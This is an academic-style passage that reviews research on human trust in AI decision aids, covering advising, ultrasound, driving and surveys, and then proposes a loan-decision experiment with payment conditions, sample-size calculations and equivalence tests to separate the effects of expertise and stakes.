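Kim and colleagues accept that trust requires perceived risk, and they chose academic advising partly because its stakes are moderate. But only a real student would face those stakes. The participants didn't have to take any of the courses, and they received $4.50 whether or not the advisor was competent.

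In a follow-up study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) moved the design to medicine. They asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Participants watched a video of a technician performing the scan, either without mistakes or with two mistakes that he corrected. He used a reference book, an AI that he asked to check the scan, or an AI that monitored it automatically. The scan always succeeded in the end. Kim and colleagues then analysed these results together with those from the advising study.

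Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the expert in both settings, with no clear difference in how much. The arrangement of the AI mattered more in medicine, but only for one of the eight ratings that the two studies shared. This was the expert's perceived expertise, on a 7-point scale:

| How the expert worked | Academic advisor | Ultrasound technician |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
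| Asked an AI to check | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

This doesn't show that people care more about AI oversight when the stakes are higher. The medical stakes were no more real than the academic ones, since the participants had no blood clot and they too received a flat $4.50. The subject also changed along with the imagined stakes, so the comparison can't separate their effects. People may expect different things of a technician and an advisor even when equally little is at stake.

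The presentation also changed, from an interactive session in the advising study to a shorter video in the medical study. The technician without AI looked things up in a book twice during the scan, even when he had made no mistake, which may have made him seem inexperienced. Automatic monitoring raised his perceived expertise only to the advisors' level. This could mean that the monitoring removed the impression of inexperience, not that people valued AI more in a medical setting. Kim and colleagues decline to conclude that medical risk or stakes caused the difference.

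The two studies show that people can adjust their trust ratings without expertise or real stakes if somebody points out mistakes. Participants had nothing to lose, and their role gave them no way to judge the expert's work independently. Their trust in the expert still fell when a mistake came to light, even though the AI or a book had corrected it. However, this evidence concerns trust in a human. The AI never made a mistake in either study, so participants had no such reason to lower their trust in it. They also never had to rely on anyone, and only said whether they would use the expert again.

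### Where the losses are real

Road tests come much closer to real danger. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee studied 30 people, with and without experience of such automation, driving a Toyota Corolla with driver assistance. The researchers collected ratings of trust and perceived risk, along with data on the drivers' behaviour and physical responses. A driver who relied too much on the car could have had a real accident.

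Even a road test can't easily isolate the effect of stakes, because the dangerous moments are often also the ones that automation handles worst. Suppose a driver reports less trust and takes over the steering when a lorry cuts in front of her. She may be responding to the higher stakes, or she may have good reason to think the car will react too slowly. A bank has the same problem if it compares large loans with small ones. A default on a large loan is a bigger loss, but large loans may also be more complicated and harder for the tool to assess.

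Real stakes also don't guarantee that people perceive a risk. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants' sense of danger faded from the first round to the last, especially at 70 metres, although the drop stayed the same. Similarly, after a thousand applications without a serious default, the loan officer may feel no more at risk than the crowd worker does, even though she would still have to answer for a default.

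## What study could separate the effects of expertise and stakes?

To separate the effects of expertise and stakes, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment, along with whether people see explanations. None of the experiments described so far did this. Loan decisions would suit such a study because lay people can understand the task, experts do it for a living, and banks know how past loans turned out. Loan officers and lay people would use the same AI tool to judge the same applications, with and without explanations. Half of each group would lose money for wrong decisions, and the other half would receive a fixed sum.

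### How often do researchers put anything at stake?

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveys 83 papers on trust in AI systems that help people make decisions. It looks for three elements of trust: the person's vulnerability, positive expectations of the system, and an attitude that may or may not lead to action. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. All 11 described trust as an attitude, but only three mentioned vulnerability.

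Vulnerability was also scarce in the experiments, and twelve studies had none. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 48 used virtual consequences, such as game points or a simulated car crash, and 20 used real ones (some used both). Only four studies combined a bonus for good decisions with a fine for bad ones. Virtual dangers may not convince participants, who rated the credibility of one simulated emergency evacuation at 1.5 out of 7.

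Few researchers controlled what participants expected of the system at the start. In two studies they stated its accuracy, and in four they described it more vaguely as reliable or experienced. Researchers used a questionnaire to try to measure attitudes in 56 of the 66 quantitative studies of trust. But in 19 of the 32 papers with a multi-question scale, they had altered the scale without checking that it still measured trust.

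There is no clear evidence that practice has improved. Mehrotra and colleagues, who covered research from 2012 to June 2022, found that 78% of user studies included some risk. But only 22% offered performance bonuses, compared with 18% that used money as an incentive in the earlier survey. Only one study used an inherently dangerous task, taking apart traction batteries for recycling. About two thirds of the studies recruited non-experts. The two reviews cover overlapping years and selected papers differently, so the small difference between them is not evidence of a trend.

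*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Bonuses were more common in these papers, 52 of which mentioned one, but only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. One of the 12 varied the amount at stake and found no effect on lay people's trust in a model, at least within the small range it tested.

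### Who takes part

The experts would be loan officers with several years' experience, and the lay people would never have worked in lending. Both groups would take a test instead of rating their own knowledge. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, notes that the self-ratings it used may partly reflect self-confidence or familiarity. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), another study of financial advice, used an objective test of financial literacy and found that trust predicted intended reliance slightly better among people with higher scores.

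The test should have two parts. In the first, people predict whether past borrowers repaid. Loan officers may not do much better than lay people at this, because defaults often follow a lost job or an illness that nobody could have foreseen. In the second, people read pairs of reasons for refusing a loan and pick the one a competent lender would accept. The second part matters more, because the hypothesis about expertise is that novices can't judge explanations.

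Researchers can't randomly assign people to a career in lending, and loan officers will differ from lay people in age, income and experience with AI. It would help to add a third group by teaching a random subset of the lay people what lenders look for, much as Han and colleagues taught students to tell male butterflies from female ones. If the trained lay people then responded to explanations as loan officers do, knowledge would be the likely reason.

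### What they do and what they can lose

Each participant judges 48 past applications, 24 with each of two versions of the tool. One version lists the three facts that most influenced its recommendation, and the other gives only the recommendation. Half of the participants start with the version that lists the facts. Each version gives the correct recommendation for 16 of its 24 applications (67%), and participants learn this figure at the start so that everyone begins with the same expectations. Vereschak and colleagues report that researchers treat an accuracy of 60% to 70% as the minimum for studying trust rather than distrust.

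Everyone receives the same base pay, which they can't lose. People in the loss condition also start with £12 and lose 25p for every wrong final decision. If a pilot study showed that people get about 36 of the 48 decisions right, those in the loss condition would keep about £9 on average. People in the flat-pay condition should then receive a fixed £9, so that average pay is the same in both. Because 25p may mean less to a loan officer than to a crowd worker, the pilot should also find sums that the two groups take equally seriously.

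Researchers could charge participants for every wrong decision, whatever the AI recommended. This avoids encouraging the behaviour they want to measure, which Kaur and colleagues point out is a problem with rewarding appropriate reliance directly. It also avoids giving people a reason to distrust the AI, as paying them only for catching its errors would. The charge should be the same for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, or people with money at stake might just refuse more applicants.

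Even paying people for accuracy can change how hard they work without changing their trust. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some participants had access to an AI whose advice was nearly always wrong. In three experiments, each with more than 800 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first experiment, the payments raised the share of right answers from 28% to 33% among people who had no AI. These people had no AI to distrust, so they probably just tried harder or took more care. There was no such gain in the second experiment, so the effect may not be reliable.

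Researchers could test whether stakes change effort by having participants judge six applications without the AI after learning how they will be paid. If the people who can lose money are slower and more accurate on these six, some of their later caution with the AI may come from trying harder in general.

When and how often participants are told about the money may matter too. Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned it only once in their first experiment with stakes, and people's requests for AI advice fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. In the second, they repeated the terms before every question, and requests fell more, from 5.27 to 4.53. They had also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not explain the larger drop. Reminders are still easy to include. Participants in the loan study should learn the terms before their first paid decision, answer a question to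 check that they understood them, and see on every screen that an error costs 25p.

The high-stakes and low-stakes conditions should differ only in payment. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures with an AI's help. One group could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The other could lose £1.50 if their accuracy fell below 75%, and read that the disease was mild. The first group took longer over each diagnosis and accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, but reported about the same trust. Because the bonus, the accuracy target and the stated severity of the disease all differed, any of them could have changed people's behaviour. With only 24 people in one group and 28 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust of half a standard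 deviation.

### Is it fair to make participants lose money?

Participants in the loss condition would lose money partly because the tool gave them advice that the researchers knew was bad. This is easier to justify if participants can lose only part of a bonus, know the largest possible loss before they agree to take part, and can leave with their base pay at any time. Kaur and colleagues warn against harsh penalties and very large bonuses because both put pressure on people who may need the money.

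Some researchers avoid the problem by only pretending that money is at risk. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50, told them about the deception afterwards and asked them to confirm their consent. But crowd workers take part in many studies, and those who learn that one threatened loss was false may not believe the next. Miller also lists deception as a way to create a sense of risk, though with clear ethical concerns. Small real losses seem preferable here, since the average payment is the same in both conditions.

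A poor score could also harm loan officers' careers if their employer saw it, a risk that crowd workers don't face. Researchers should therefore recruit the officers through a professional association, or at least promise that no bank will see anyone's answers.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses differ on when explanations will change reported trust. Explanations could raise reported trust, or lower it by revealing a tool's weaknesses.

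| Hypothesis | Lay people, flat pay | Lay people, possible loss | Loan officers, flat pay | Loan officers, possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise is necessary | No change | No change | Change | Change |
| Stakes are necessary | No change | Change | No change | Change |
| Both are necessary | No change | No change | No change | Change |
| Either is enough | No change | Change | Change | Change |
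| Neither is necessary | Change | Change | Change | Change |
| Explanations don't affect trust | No change | No change | No change | No change |

We would expect the result in the fifth row if earlier experiments had been too small. If stakes affect only how people act, participants who can lose money will report the same trust as the others but check the tool more often or follow different recommendations.

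### What to measure, and in what order

1. Before any payment terms, participants take the expertise test and rate their general readiness to trust technology.
2. The researchers randomly assign the payment condition, explain the terms and give participants six applications to judge alone.
3. Participants read about the tool's accuracy and give a first trust rating.
4. For each of the next 24 applications, they submit an answer, see the recommendation and submit a final answer. Before the final answer, they may open the applicant's full credit file, which takes 15 seconds to load.
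5. They fill in the full trust questionnaire, then say how worried they were about losing money.
6. They repeat steps 4 and 5 with the other version of the tool.
7. They learn their results, and the researchers answer questions.

The main outcome is the score on the questionnaire's trust items, with distrust scored separately. The researchers also record how often people accept right and wrong recommendations, how often they switch after disagreeing, and how many files they open. The slow credit file makes checking take time, as it does at work. Schrills and colleagues found no sign that an early trust rating influences later behaviour, though it could in principle.

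Participants get no feedback until the end, because immediate feedback would let everyone judge the tool by its results. Real loan officers also wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. Without feedback, though, participants who are slowly losing money won't notice. Their answers to the question about worry show whether they felt at risk anyway.

Miller argues that researchers must also vary how good the system is, because higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Another 60 lay people could use a version that is right about only 10 of 24 applications, and be told this at the start. Their ratings would also show whether the questionnaire is sensitive enough.

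### How many people would it take?

Suppose explanations change trust by 0.3 standard deviations. If different people see the two versions, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 175 people in each group (n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.3²), or 350 in total. But this only shows whether explanations matter at all. To show that they matter when people can lose money and not otherwise, researchers must compare two differences, which is called testing an interaction. They subtract the effect of explanations under flat pay from the effect under possible loss. The result depends on four group averages instead of two, so its variance is twice as large and each group must be twice as big:

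n = 4 × 2.80² / 0.3² ≈ 350

The four groups need 1,400 participants in total. The same calculation applies to expertise, so 700 of the participants must be loan officers. The median study in Vereschak and colleagues' survey had 48 participants.

Extra lay people can only partly make up for a shortage of experts. With 500 loan officers, researchers would need about 1,150 lay people to detect the interaction. With fewer than about 350 officers, no number of lay people would be enough, because the estimate for the officers alone would be too uncertain.

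Repeated measures, which compare people with themselves as the egg-cooking experiment did, reduce these numbers, so everyone in the proposed study uses both versions of the tool. The saving depends on the correlation r between each person's two ratings. The total falls to (1 − r)/2 of its former size, which is 15% if r is 0.7:

| Where explanations change trust by 0.3 standard deviations | Different people see each version | Everyone sees both (r = 0.7) |
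|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 350 | 53 |
| At only one level of stakes, or of expertise | 1,400 | 210 |
| Only among experts who can lose money | 5,600 | 840 |

Testing for an effect of expertise would now take about 105 loan officers instead of 700. If r were only 0.5, it would take about 175. The result in the last row is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing two interactions. Even with repeated measures, 420 of the 840 people would have to be loan officers.

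When participants see both versions, the first can affect how they rate the second. Someone who has read 24 explanations knows what the tool considers and may trust the second version more, even though it explains nothing. Alternating the order keeps this effect from favouring one version overall, but the effect can still shrink the difference between them. Vereschak and colleagues mention leaving two to five days between conditions to reduce such effects. Researchers can also check the result by comparing only the ratings participants gave before seeing the other version, though that comparison is less precise.

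### How to show that explanations make no difference

Most of the hypotheses predict no change in at least one group, and a non-significant result can't confirm that. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), the study of ultrasound scans, includes the same caution about its comparison of medicine with academic advising.

An equivalence test addresses the problem. The margin is the largest difference in trust that the researchers would consider negligible. They run two tests, one to rule out a rise in trust as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. If both succeed, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. They must set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they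 could always choose one wide enough for both tests to succeed.

A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be reasonable, since it is below the effect of 0.3 that the study aims to detect. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.7 and explanations appear to raise trust by 0.05 standard deviations in one of the four groups. With 53 people in that group, the interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.23. The result is inconclusive because the interval extends past the margin. With 130 people, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.16, which is within the margin, so the researchers can call the effect negligible.

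Each group needs about 130 people for the test to have an 80% chance of showing that explanations have no effect, if they truly have none. Four groups require 520 people, including 260 loan officers, not counting the trained lay people or those who use the worse tool.

Researchers who can't find 260 loan officers could start by recruiting the 260 lay people online. If explanations changed lay people's trust only when they could lose money, lack of stakes would explain the equal ratings in earlier experiments better than lack of expertise. If explanations changed trust under both kinds of payment, neither expertise nor stakes would be necessary. If the effect were negligible under both, stakes alone would not be enough, and the researchers would need to test loan officers to find out whether expertise is enough.
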